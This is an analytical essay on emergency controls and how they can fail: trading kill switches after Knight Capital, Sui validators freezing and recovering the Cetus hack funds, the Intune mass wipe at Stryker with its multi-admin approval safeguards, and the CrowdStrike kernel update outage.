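The rule does not mention a kill switch, a control that stops a firm's trading or withdraws its orders in an emergency, but the limits it requires could have had a similar effect at Knight. The account that accumulated the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring tool relied on staff to notice problems, did not display the limits and sent no automatic alerts.

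Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when profits or losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another group lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on test data. Knight then changed the system involved so that it would stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed similar protection.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did not find that staff lacked permission to disconnect SMARS. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

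### Who can use the switch in the EU

The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

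Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because SMARS would have kept sending new ones. The regulation separately requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Restarting needs more care than stopping, because a system that is still faulty will do more damage.

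The regulation requires compliance staff, who check that a firm follows the rules, to have direct access to the kill switch or be able to contact someone who does at any time. They need a general understanding of the algorithms but not the ability to repair them. The regulation restricts software changes more tightly. Someone designated by senior management must review every material change beforehand, and the firm must limit and monitor the people with critical access to its systems.

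Organisations outside the firm can also have the power to stop its trading. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange can cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The exchange can do this without being able to access or change the program that sent the orders.

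A firm can also limit which orders each use of the switch cancels. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the help page for a trading platform's kill screen, describes cancelling orders by customer, account, trader, stock or algorithm, with the option to cancel only purchases or only sales. The user has to confirm the request. These options work only if the firm knows where each order came from, which is why the EU requires firms to be able to identify the responsible trader and algorithm.

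### The cost of a wrongful halt

A wrongful halt leaves customers' orders unfilled, perhaps while prices move against them. The firm loses business and may be unable to reduce the risk on positions it already holds. Reconnecting lets the firm trade again but doesn't recover the trades it missed. A malicious employee could use the switch when the firm most needed to trade.

Other investors may suffer as well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) notes that algorithmic firms are a major source of liquidity. Others therefore rely on them being ready to buy and sell, and if a large firm suddenly withdrew, or several did at once, prices could move sharply. For this reason, the EU requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends gradual shutdown procedures when one button controls a whole system.

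For a single firm, a mistaken halt can still cost much less than a late one. Suppose a needless ten-minute halt costs $1 million, while letting a serious fault run for another ten minutes costs $100 million, roughly Knight's average rate of loss. Halting is then better if the chance of a serious fault is above about 1%. The $1 million is invented, and staff would not know the cost of the fault in advance. But the large difference explains why a firm might let people stop trading on weak evidence while requiring much stronger evidence for changing software.

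### Trading controls in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that firms have improved their automatic limits but still have trouble with the procedures around them. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten firms that trade by algorithm and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At many, the firm's own gateway blocked any order that breached a limit. But some firms had no formal written procedures for deploying algorithms, and some compliance staff understood the controls poorly. A kill switch would be of limited use to those staff if they could not recognise when to use it.

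In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, published non-binding guidance titled *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch. It also states that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. To catch loops, ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order. Such a check could have stopped Power Peg once it had filled the first parent order.

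The briefing also calls for hard blocks, which are limits that traders cannot override on their own. These can obstruct the sale of a very large position, which may require orders bigger than the limit allows. The EU regulation lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

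American brokers can raise credit limits temporarily in much the same way. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises firms that lacked adequate procedures for approving these increases or for making sure that limits returned to their original values. If nobody restores the old limit, the temporary permission to trade in larger amounts stays in place.

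## Freezing and returning stolen funds on the Sui blockchain

Knight needed one permission to stop trading and a much more dangerous one to unwind its positions. Similarly, stopping a thief from spending money stolen on a blockchain takes less power than returning it to its owners. In 2025 the operators of the Sui blockchain did both after a single theft.

### Signatures and validators

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which digital assets, kept by many computers whose operators don't have to trust one another. On Sui, these operators are called validators. Each asset belongs to an address, which works like an account number, and each address has a private key that only its owner should know. To move an asset, the owner signs a transaction with the key, and the validators check the signature. According to *Security*, a page of Sui's documentation, nobody can move an owner's assets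 without the owner's signature, even if a few validators malfunction or are dishonest.

Holders of SUI, the network's own token, assign their tokens to validators they trust, and a validator's voting power depends on how many tokens it has been assigned, which is called its stake. The network executes a transaction only after validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power have agreed to it. Validators that together hold more than a third can therefore block any transaction by ignoring it. Getting the network to accept a transaction that its rules forbid is harder, because validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power must run software with rules that allow it.

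### The theft from Cetus

Cetus is an exchange on Sui where people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. On 22 May 2025 an attacker emptied many of those pools. The crypto research firm Four Pillars traces the theft to a shared code library that Cetus used. A check that should have rejected numbers longer than 192 bits allowed numbers of up to 256 bits, so the attacker could deposit a tiny amount, receive credit for an enormous one and withdraw other people's tokens.

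Cetus disabled its main pools within 30 minutes, but the attacker had already taken about $223 million, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The attacker was also moving money to Ethereum, a separate blockchain where Sui's validators have no authority. Cetus later offered a $6 million bounty for the return of about $56 million held there, according to The Block's *Cetus offers $6 million white hat deal to recover stolen ETH* (2025).

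Within 80 minutes of the attack, Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the attacker's addresses. Once the validators refusing them held more than 33% of the stake, about $162 million, or 73% of the stolen money, could no longer move.

### Freezing the funds with a deny list

The validators used a deny list, a set of addresses in a configuration file on each validator's computer. The software ignores any transaction from an address on the list. Haotian's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* compares the result to a bank card that every cash machine rejects. The attacker still had the private keys, and the blockchain still recorded the attacker as the owner of the assets.

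An operator can edit this file without anyone's approval, but one operator ignoring an address achieves little. Chainflow, a company that runs a Sui validator and supported the freeze, points out that validators on any blockchain can ignore an address. It thinks the number of parties who have to cooperate matters more than the mechanism. On Sui, 19 entities controlled more than a third of the stake.

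Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* reports that the validators updated their files in coordination with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network. A commentator using the name 0x_Todd, whose post appears with Haotian's analysis, believed that most validators adopted the foundation's list automatically. The foundation told Blockworks that it could not block addresses or control validators. That may accurately describe its permissions, but if most validators install whatever list it publishes, it can in effect freeze an address.

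A mistaken freeze is easier to reverse than a mistaken transfer, because the owner still has the assets and validators can remove the address from the list. Until they do, the owner can't repay a loan or sell while prices fall, and a permanent freeze costs the owner as much as confiscation. The people who impose a freeze don't receive the money, so the power is less attractive to thieves, but it could still be used for extortion or political pressure.

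### Moving funds without the owner's signature

The deny list could not return funds to Cetus's users, because ignoring transactions does not move assets. Mysten Labs, which develops Sui's software, proposed a code change to add an "allow list" that would let a recovery transaction chosen in advance bypass the signature check. Mysten Labs withdrew the proposal within hours after criticism from the community, according to Blockworks.

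Cetus then asked for a vote on recovering the funds. The Sui Foundation published the terms, opened voting on 27 May and excluded its own stake from the count. Validators voted in proportion to their stake, and token holders could take part only by moving their tokens to a validator whose vote they preferred. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more yes than no, so just over a quarter of the eligible stake could have been enough. That is less than the share needed to freeze an address. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and voting closed after two days.

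The approved change let a designated address act as each of the attacker's two addresses, for one specified transaction per address. The software identified each transaction by its digest, a short code calculated from the transaction's contents. Altering the amount or destination would change the digest, so the permission would no longer apply. According to Sui Foundation's *SIP 68*, the text put to validators, the transactions would also check the outcome of the vote before moving the assets. Sui's documentation of address aliases describes how owners can now name other addresses to sign for them, whereas in the Cetus recovery the network named a signer against the owner's wishes.

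The money went to a wallet that required four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two keys each. The foundation planned for Cetus to propose payments and OtterSec to check them against the published recovery plan. The foundation itself planned to sign only if another signer could not. Any two of them could therefore spend the money, but none could alone. This meant Cetus and the foundation could make a payment without the auditor's approval.

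### What the vote changed

The permission granted for the recovery was about as narrow as it could be. Whoever controlled the designated address could carry out neither transaction, either one, or both. In the earlier model, these options make up a reachable set of four states, and in each state any money moved goes only to the recovery wallet.

The validators could have done far more, because the signature rule is part of the software they run. If enough of them run a version with a different exception, that exception applies, and they could have named any address on Sui and any destination. The vote neither reduced this power nor gave it to anyone new, and its terms did not require another vote before the next recovery.

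In November 2026, Sui's published protocol code still contained a list of addresses that may act for other addresses in specified transactions. The list's format accepts any pair of addresses. A single operator can't add an entry because, according to Mysten Labs' *ProtocolConfig*, changing such a setting requires a new version of the protocol. But developers would not have to design the mechanism again to recover other stolen funds.

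The approved change closely resembled the one Mysten Labs had withdrawn, since both let a transaction chosen in advance go through without the attacker's signature. The vote mainly added public consent, because validators had to record a position they could not change later and that the people whose tokens they held could see. Such a vote makes a secret or hasty transfer less likely, but it offers little protection to someone whose funds most validators want to seize.

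It is also unclear how independently the 90.9% voted. Chainflow notes that many validators hold significant stake from the foundation. The foundation could not vote directly because the count excluded its own stake, but a validator might still hesitate to oppose an organisation that could move that stake to other validators. Blockworks makes a similar point about the freeze, on which validators had no formal vote.

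### Arguments for and against recovery

Defenders of the recovery argue that it protected property, which is also the purpose of the signature rule, and that leaving the money with the thief would have followed the rule but defeated that purpose. Nobody seriously disputed that the money was stolen. The validators acted openly, almost unanimously and on a fixed list of assets. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that Cetus could promise to restore everything taken from its pools by combining the recovered money with its own treasury and a loan from the foundation. Four Pillars adds that many institutions would prefer a network that can intervene under clear rules to one that can never help them.

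Critics respond that the same software change, with a different address in it, would take an honest person's savings. Many people use blockchains because they do not want a bank, a company or a government to be able to do this. Blockworks reports concern that regulators could compel validators to use the power. Once validators have shown that they can seize funds, they can no longer tell a court or a government that it is impossible. A head of research at the investment firm CMT Digital told Jakobson that "freeze first, govern later" opens the way to less justifiable interventions. He still regarded the Sui decision as legitimate social consensus, but said that acting on a government's request would have been a different matter.

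The critics are right that the power to return stolen funds is closely tied to the power to take anyone's funds. Their argument is weaker against the May 2025 recovery itself, because validators would still have had this power if they had refused to use it. Refusing would have avoided setting a precedent, but it would have cost Cetus's users $162 million.

Four Pillars supports intervention but was disappointed by how Sui did it. The flaw was in software that Cetus chose to use, so it was unclear why the whole network should take responsibility. Nobody had decided beforehand how large or certain a theft had to be for validators to step in. In ordinary finance, courts make such decisions. In November 2026, for example, the exchange Binance said it had obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi after a hack (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order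 for stolen crypto*). The Sui vote had no judge to hear an objection from the person losing the assets, which made little difference when the thief was obvious but would be a serious problem in a disputed case.

### The DAO fork and stablecoin freezes

Ethereum faced a similar choice in 2016, after an attacker took funds from the DAO, an investment fund run by software. The community returned the money through a hard fork, a rule change incompatible with the old software. People who objected could not stop the recovery on the main network, but they continued to run the unaltered blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic. Sui's recovery did not cause a split like this.

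Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, have a narrower power that far fewer parties control. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how Tether and Circle can block addresses from using their tokens. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, which shows that issuers don't use this power only in response to theft. Sui's *Regulated Currencies* explains that issuers on Sui can also create a currency with its own deny list, which doesn't affect other assets at the same address.

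| Power | Who has to agree | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sui validators' deny list | Validators with more than a third of voting power | Stops every transaction from an address |
| Sui recovery upgrade | Validators with more than two-thirds of voting power | Moves assets without the owner's signature |
| Stablecoin freeze | The issuer | Stops one currency at an address |
| DAO fork | Enough of the Ethereum community to adopt new rules | Reassigns assets, while objectors can keep the old record |

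These powers are fairly common. Elem and Talmon cite a survey that found fund-freezing functions on 16 of 166 blockchains and concluded that another 19 could add them with minor changes.

### How much emergency powers save

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency powers could have applied in 601 of them, which had combined losses of $9.6 billion. The 52 interventions whose timing and outcome they could verify protected about $1.6 billion.

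| Who decided | Cases | Value protected | Containment success | Typical time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group of keyholders | 38 | $0.55 billion | 38.0% | About 30 minutes |
| Delegated council | 9 | $0.88 billion | 54.4% | 60–90 minutes |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | $0.17 billion | 87.8% | Days to weeks |

The comparison misleadingly makes votes appear to work best. The Sui recovery is one of the five cases in the last row, and its $162 million would make up nearly all of the value there. Validators had frozen that money five days before voting began. Without the freeze, the attacker could have moved it while validators were still discussing the terms. Elem and Talmon also caution that the group is small and that several of its cases combine a fast freeze with a later vote.

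Speed matters when freezing stolen funds because thieves move them quickly. The security firm Blockaid studied 60 attacks in which thieves took $1.18 billion. They moved the funds in a median of 17 minutes, and victims got back only 0.8%, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*. Even the keyholders' typical 30 minutes would often be too slow. A vote is therefore a practical check on returning funds that are already frozen, but too slow to be a check on freezing them.

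Elem and Talmon found that interventions targeting particular accounts or functions had a median containment success of 25.8%, against 10.0% for those that paused whole applications or networks. The targeted interventions were also slightly faster, at 90 minutes against 114. Targeting may not have caused the better results, since responders may pause a whole network only when an attack is already out of control.

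A freeze that is too narrow can also leave the thief other ways to move the funds. In November 2025 the operators of another blockchain, Sonic, froze an attacker's addresses within two hours. But the attacker could still authorise transfers by signing approvals for an unfrozen address to use, and 78.5% of the funds escaped.

Expiry dates involve a similar trade-off. The exchange Balancer let its team pause each pool only for a fixed period, so that users would eventually not have to trust the team. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the pools whose period was still running but could do nothing for the older ones. StakeWise, an application that lost tokens in the same attack, had given an emergency power to a group of seven keyholders, only one of which was its core team. The group used the power to recover $20.7 million, and the team then started a vote on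 giving up the power. Unlike the Sui vote, such a vote reduces the power itself if it passes and the code is changed accordingly.

### How often people abuse these powers

The savings are only half of the calculation, and Elem and Talmon do not report how often anyone abused or compromised an emergency power. Their model gives each arrangement an expected cost:

Expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability of incident × (time to contain × damage per minute + disruption)

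The sum covers every type of incident. The standing cost represents the trust lost by having the power, even if nobody uses it. Its estimate includes an adjustment for public opinion, based on software that rated the tone of 271 online posts. The average rating was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, almost exactly neutral, but opinions about a power are a poor substitute for a record of its misuse.

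An example with invented numbers shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. If keyholders can stop it in 30 minutes and a council would take 90, the keyholders save $60 million when it happens, or $6 million a year on average. But if someone who stole the keys could take $1 billion, an additional 0.6% annual chance of such a theft would cancel that saving. Nobody could confirm a probability that low from 52 cases, even with a full record of abuses.

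Attackers have targeted both keys and votes. In October 2024, attackers compromised the hardware wallets of developers at Radiant Capital, a lending application, and stole $50 million. Elem and Talmon also cite Qian, who attributes more than $300 million in losses to attacks on votes and other collective decisions in blockchain organisations. Some of those attackers borrowed voting tokens for the few seconds they needed them.

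A case from September 2026 combined an attack on a vote with a recovery much like Sui's. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down. That was enough to pass a proposal giving the attacker control of two applications that held $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before operators paused Neutron and then the connected Cosmos Hub network. While Cosmos Hub was paused for about 24 hours, its validators moved about 1.73 million of the network's tokens from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of validator companies. Buying a majority on Sui would cost vastly more, but a vote weighted by tokens protects users only while enough tokens to control the vote cost more than an attacker could gain from it.

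## The remote wipe of Stryker's devices

Many companies can change their employees' laptops and phones without the employees' approval, much as Sui's validators moved assets without the holder's signature. They use a device management system, also called an endpoint management system, to install software, change settings, enforce security rules and remotely erase enrolled devices. In March 2026, intruders reportedly used such a system to erase tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment, hospital beds and replacement joints.

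### What a remote wipe is for

A laptop left in a taxi may hold customer records and saved passwords, and whoever has it now has no reason to help erase them. *How to Set Up Multi Admin Approval for Three New Device Actions*, a guide to Microsoft's device management service Intune, describes a wipe as a factory reset that removes all corporate and personal data from lost, stolen or repurposed devices. A wipe works against a thief because it removes everything and doesn't need the holder's cooperation, and both properties also make it useful to an intruder.

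| Property of the wipe | Against a thief | In an intruder's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Works from a distance | The company need not find the device | The intruder can be in another country |
| Needs no consent | The thief cannot refuse | The employee cannot refuse |
| Acts quickly | The thief has less time to copy data | The company has less time to react |
| Erases everything | Nothing useful remains | Work and personal files both disappear |
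| Works on any enrolled device | The company can respond whichever device goes missing | One account can erase them all |

A wipe is also harder to reverse than opening a circuit breaker or freezing an address. Someone has to set the device up again, and any file without a copy elsewhere is gone. Designers can't add a way to undo the wipe from the device itself, because a thief could use it. Backups reduce the harm if the intruder can't erase them too.

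It would be hard to make a remote wipe require physical access, a delay or the consent of the person holding the device without making it useless against thieves. Limiting how many devices can be erased at once is easier. A company must be able to erase any one of its devices, because it can't know which will go missing, but it almost never has to erase all of them. Similarly, the off switch in smart meters could disconnect more customers at once than it needed to.

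### The attack of 11 March 2026

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe a cyberattack on 11 March that disrupted the company's Microsoft systems worldwide and interrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker said at first that it had found no malware. On 23 March it said that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. The updates do not give the number of affected devices or mention Intune.

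The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), named Stryker in an alert on 18 March about the misuse of legitimate endpoint management software. Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert. The next day the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The ministry, under the name Handala, had used one of them to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology company, which the department did not name. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the details in the FBI's affidavit matched the Stryker attack, and that the authorities had confirmed Handala was behind it.

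The more detailed account of a mass wipe comes from unnamed sources. One told the news site BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel republished, that the intruders used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00, or more than 400 a minute. BleepingComputer also reported that the intruders had the privileges of a Global Administrator, a role with broad powers over a company's Microsoft systems. *Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a similar account that a source gave to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity. The two outlets may have relied on the same person.

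Handala made much larger claims, saying it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems and stolen about 50 terabytes of data, according to McCann's (2026) *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*. Stryker said its investigators had found no indication of data theft. Help Net Security's *Secure endpoint management systems immediately, CISA urges* nevertheless repeated both figures without attributing them to the attackers.

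Stryker employs 56,000 people, according to Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*. That makes the press figure 1.4 devices per employee and Handala's 3.6. The smaller number is easier to believe for laptops and phones, but Handala also counted servers. Stryker has not confirmed either figure in its updates.

If the press accounts are right, Intune received a permitted command from an authorised account, as the control systems in Ukraine had in 2015. Zero Day also describes an unconfirmed post by an employee in Australia who reported losing all the personal data on their own devices, which were enrolled in the company's system. A command that erased only company data would have spared those files. The employee also reported being locked out of many accounts because the login codes came from the phone. Wiping phones can therefore also lock out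 people needed for the recovery.

### Effects on Stryker's business

Stryker told investors on 9 April that its factories, ordering and distribution were fully operational again (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). It had also concluded that the attack materially affected its first-quarter results, meaning the effect was large enough to matter to investors.

Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for that quarter, lists sales of $6.02 billion, up 2.6% from a year earlier. Sales had grown by between 10% and nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. Gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, fell from 63.8% to 63.3%. Higher manufacturing and supply costs, which Stryker attributes primarily to factories standing idle after the attack, alone reduced the margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million. Adjusted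 earnings per share fell 8.5% to $2.60. Unadjusted net earnings rose, largely because the company had paid heavy acquisition costs a year earlier.

Stryker has not said how much the attack cost in total. Its chief executive told analysts that it "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat, and the company expected to recover most of the lost sales later in the year. It kept its 2026 forecast. The attack did not affect the safety of Stryker's products, but shipping delays led hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Britain's National Health Service had to set up an interim ordering system.

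### CISA's advice and the second administrator

CISA's alert advises organisations to apply least privilege to administrative roles and to limit the users and devices each role covers. It also recommends that administrators use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and that a second administrator approve high-impact changes, including wipes, scripts and changes to roles.

Microsoft (2026), in guidance that CISA endorsed, explains that a company can label its devices and limit each administrator to devices with certain labels, such as those for one region. If a company divided 80,000 devices evenly among 20 regional administrators, an intruder with one regional account could erase 4,000. Health-ISAC's *Best Practices* (2026), from a group that shares security information among health organisations, also recommends removing the bulk wipe permission from everyday roles. Neither measure stops an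 intruder who takes over an account with authority over every region. Microsoft therefore advises against using such accounts for daily tasks and recommends granting their powers only for limited periods.

Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes how the second approval works. An administrator who orders a wipe can attach a written reason, and Intune holds the command for a member of a designated approver group to approve or reject. After approval, the first administrator must return and select "Complete" before Intune carries it out. Even a Global Administrator needs another administrator's approval. The rule also covers commands that other programs send to Intune. Google also uses multi-party approval for some access to its production systems.

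Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so an administrator who needs to erase a stolen laptop quickly has to contact an approver directly. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. Microsoft recommends documenting a break-glass procedure for emergencies, but if that procedure skips the second approval, an intruder who gains access to it can skip the approval too.

The feature was available before the attack. In September 2025, van der Woude's *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* explained how to apply it to wipes. Stryker has not said in its updates whether it had turned the feature on.

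### When an intruder can supply the approval

A second approval doesn't stop an intruder who controls two administrators' accounts. How often that would happen depends on whether the accounts fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of capturing a given administrator's account. If captures are independent, the chance of capturing both accounts in a particular pair is 0.04%, but if one weakness exposes every administrator's account at once, the chance stays close to 2%. Strong sign-in methods and separate, well-protected computers for administrators, which Microsoft also recommends, therefore help make the second approval more useful.

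An intruder who can create accounts and add them to the approver group could supply a false approver instead of capturing a second account, and one who can delete the approval rule doesn't need an approver. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara applies here, because the permission to wipe devices matters less than the permission to change permissions. Microsoft also lets companies require approval for changes to roles and to the approval rules themselves.

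Microsoft warns that this protection can break if a company turns on approval for role changes before assigning its approvers the role they need, because assigning that role then requires an approval that nobody can give. Microsoft's fix is to delete the rule that protects roles, wait three to five minutes, assign the role and recreate the rule. Microsoft does not mention a second approval for the deletion, although the same page lists approval rules among the things that approval can protect. If one administrator can delete the rule alone, so can an intruder using that administrator's account. If the deletion needs approval, the fix works only while another approver can still act. The coupling is high here because the corrective action removes the safeguard.

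Someone who can change permissions can also do harm without wiping anything. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports on an engineer who cut off other administrators' access to the company's network in 2023. The engineer made a $750,000 extortion demand and received 32 months in prison. Locking out administrators is especially damaging because they would normally undo the change.

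Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that CISA's recommendations harden administrators' access but do not fully address the wider architecture. It recommends placing Intune in "Tier 0", the group of systems that can control the rest of a network and so need the strictest protection. This is a reasonable addition to CISA's advice because approval inside Intune is only as strong as the system that decides who is an administrator.

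The objection holds for an intruder who controls both the accounts and the rules. Approval would still stop an intruder who had taken over only one account with permission to wipe devices, and Intune's logs would record the attempt. If the intruders at Stryker had Global Administrator access, as BleepingComputer reported, approval would have stopped them only if a Global Administrator could not create an approver or remove the rule alone.

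### A daily limit on wipes

A cap on the number of wipes would limit the damage even if an intruder got past the approval. CISA's alert and Microsoft's guidance do not propose one, but a rough calculation suggests that it would rarely delay legitimate wipes. Suppose each of 56,000 employees has one device and 1% of them lose it each year. The company then needs 560 wipes a year, or about 1.5 a day. A cap of 20 a day would be 13 times the average need. Under that cap, wiping 80,000 devices would take 4,000 days, or almost 11 years, instead of the reported three hours.

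If employees lost devices independently of one another, the company would need more than five wipes on only about two days a year. The rest of the allowance is for losses that happen together, such as a burglary at an office. Old devices need a separate arrangement, because replacing 56,000 devices every four years means erasing about 38 a day, which is over the allowance. A technician can erase those in person once they are returned to the company.

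An intruder limited to twenty wipes a day could still do harm by erasing the computers of the people who would respond to the attack, or by using up the allowance so that the company could not erase a stolen laptop. The cap also doesn't limit other commands. An administrator who can send a script to every device may be able to delete files with it, and a low cap on scripts would delay an urgent security fix that every device needs.

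The cap works only if the wipe administrator cannot raise it. Otherwise, an intruder using that account could raise the limit from 20 to 80,000 with one extra command and then send the wipes. A list showing a limit of 20 would then understate the number of devices the account could wipe by a factor of 4,000.

A company could give the permission to raise the cap only to people who cannot order wipes. They would raise it so rarely that each increase could require several approvals, with less risk of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. But this separation fails if a Global Administrator can take over both roles. The provider of the management service could instead enforce the cap and delay any increase by a day, giving staff time to notice and cancel it. But a company that lost 200 laptops in one burglary would have to choose which 20 to erase first while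 it waited for the higher limit.

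## Security software in the Windows kernel and the CrowdStrike outage

Companies install security software to stop intruders like those who attacked Stryker. This software needs more control over a computer than the employee using that computer has. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to one such product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed millions of Windows computers with no attacker involved.

### Why security software runs in the kernel

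The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, the disk and every running program. Code inside it has almost unlimited power over the machine. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where they can open a file or start another program only through the kernel. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, the kernel closes it and everything else keeps running. When kernel code attempts an invalid read, Windows stops the whole computer, because continuing could corrupt the user's data.

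Other companies can add code to the Windows kernel by supplying drivers, which were originally programs for operating hardware such as printers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's driver is notified when a program starts or a file changes, and can block malware before it does damage. The driver also loads early, because some malware starts before any user-mode program does. The security company Sophos uses five drivers, according to Watkiss's *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*. One of them can suspend an action until a Sophos program in user mode decides whether to allow it, so the software can prevent the action instead of only learning about it afterwards.

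Drivers also make security software harder to switch off. An attacker who disables it can go on to gain more privileges and spread through the organisation (*Security Software*, 2024). Windows offers security programs a protected status, but Watkiss calls this protection incomplete because an attacker can still uninstall or alter a product that doesn't guard its own files and settings. A malicious driver can shut down even a protected program, and attackers commonly use this technique. Security companies therefore want at least as much privilege as the attackers they face.

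The tools security software uses to repair damage need similar power to those that prevent it. Microsoft's antivirus, Defender, uses a driver to remove stubborn malware. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) describes how someone with administrator rights could misuse that driver to delete security software.

### The update of 19 July 2024

New versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon software go through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out channel files, which contain patterns for recognising new kinds of attack, so that it can respond quickly without changing any kernel code. Falcon's driver interpreted these files inside the kernel, so anyone who could publish one could crash every computer that received it, even though CrowdStrike describes the files as configuration data and they would probably appear that way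 in a list of permissions.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which programs exchange data. The definition of its detection patterns listed 21 input values, but the driver supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the driver never had to look up the missing value.

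On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns in Channel File 291, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st position. The next time Windows notified the driver of relevant activity, the driver looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated the data past the end of the list as a memory address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's account expands on a crash analysis in Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

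Several checks could have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a wildcard in the 21st field. A validation program examined the new patterns before release, but it assumed that the driver would supply 21 values. The driver didn't check the length of its list. Microsoft's certification covered the driver with the channel files that existed at the time, so it couldn't detect a problem in a file that CrowdStrike wrote later.

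CrowdStrike also released the file without a staged rollout, in which a small group of computers receives an update first. *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Even so, TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

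CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files and lets customers choose when and where to install them, but computers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack. Watkiss argues that security companies should release updates gradually whether or not their products use kernel drivers, because any update can change how a computer behaves.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not have used the fault to run their own code or gain extra privileges. Either could have made the damage worse.

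### Repairing computers that could not start

The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, it meant starting the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows that loads few drivers, and deleting the faulty file, Channel File 291. In the earlier model, this deletion is a fixed-target operation that can do almost no harm. But many of the computers crashed at every startup before they could receive a correction over the network, so somebody usually had to be at the machine.

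Whoever made the repair also needed permissions that allowed far more than the repair itself. Deleting a file from a Windows system folder takes administrator rights, which also allow someone to install software or remove Falcon. Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that may require a 48-digit recovery key before the computer will start in safe mode. Anyone with both the key and the computer can read the whole disk. TechTarget reported on a BitLocker workaround that might help some customers.

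Companies therefore had to give out powerful credentials quickly, sometimes to people who had never held them. A help desk that read recovery keys to employees over the phone would also have to recognise a caller who had stolen a laptop. This is a case of bundling, since the repair required deleting only one file but the credentials allowed much more.

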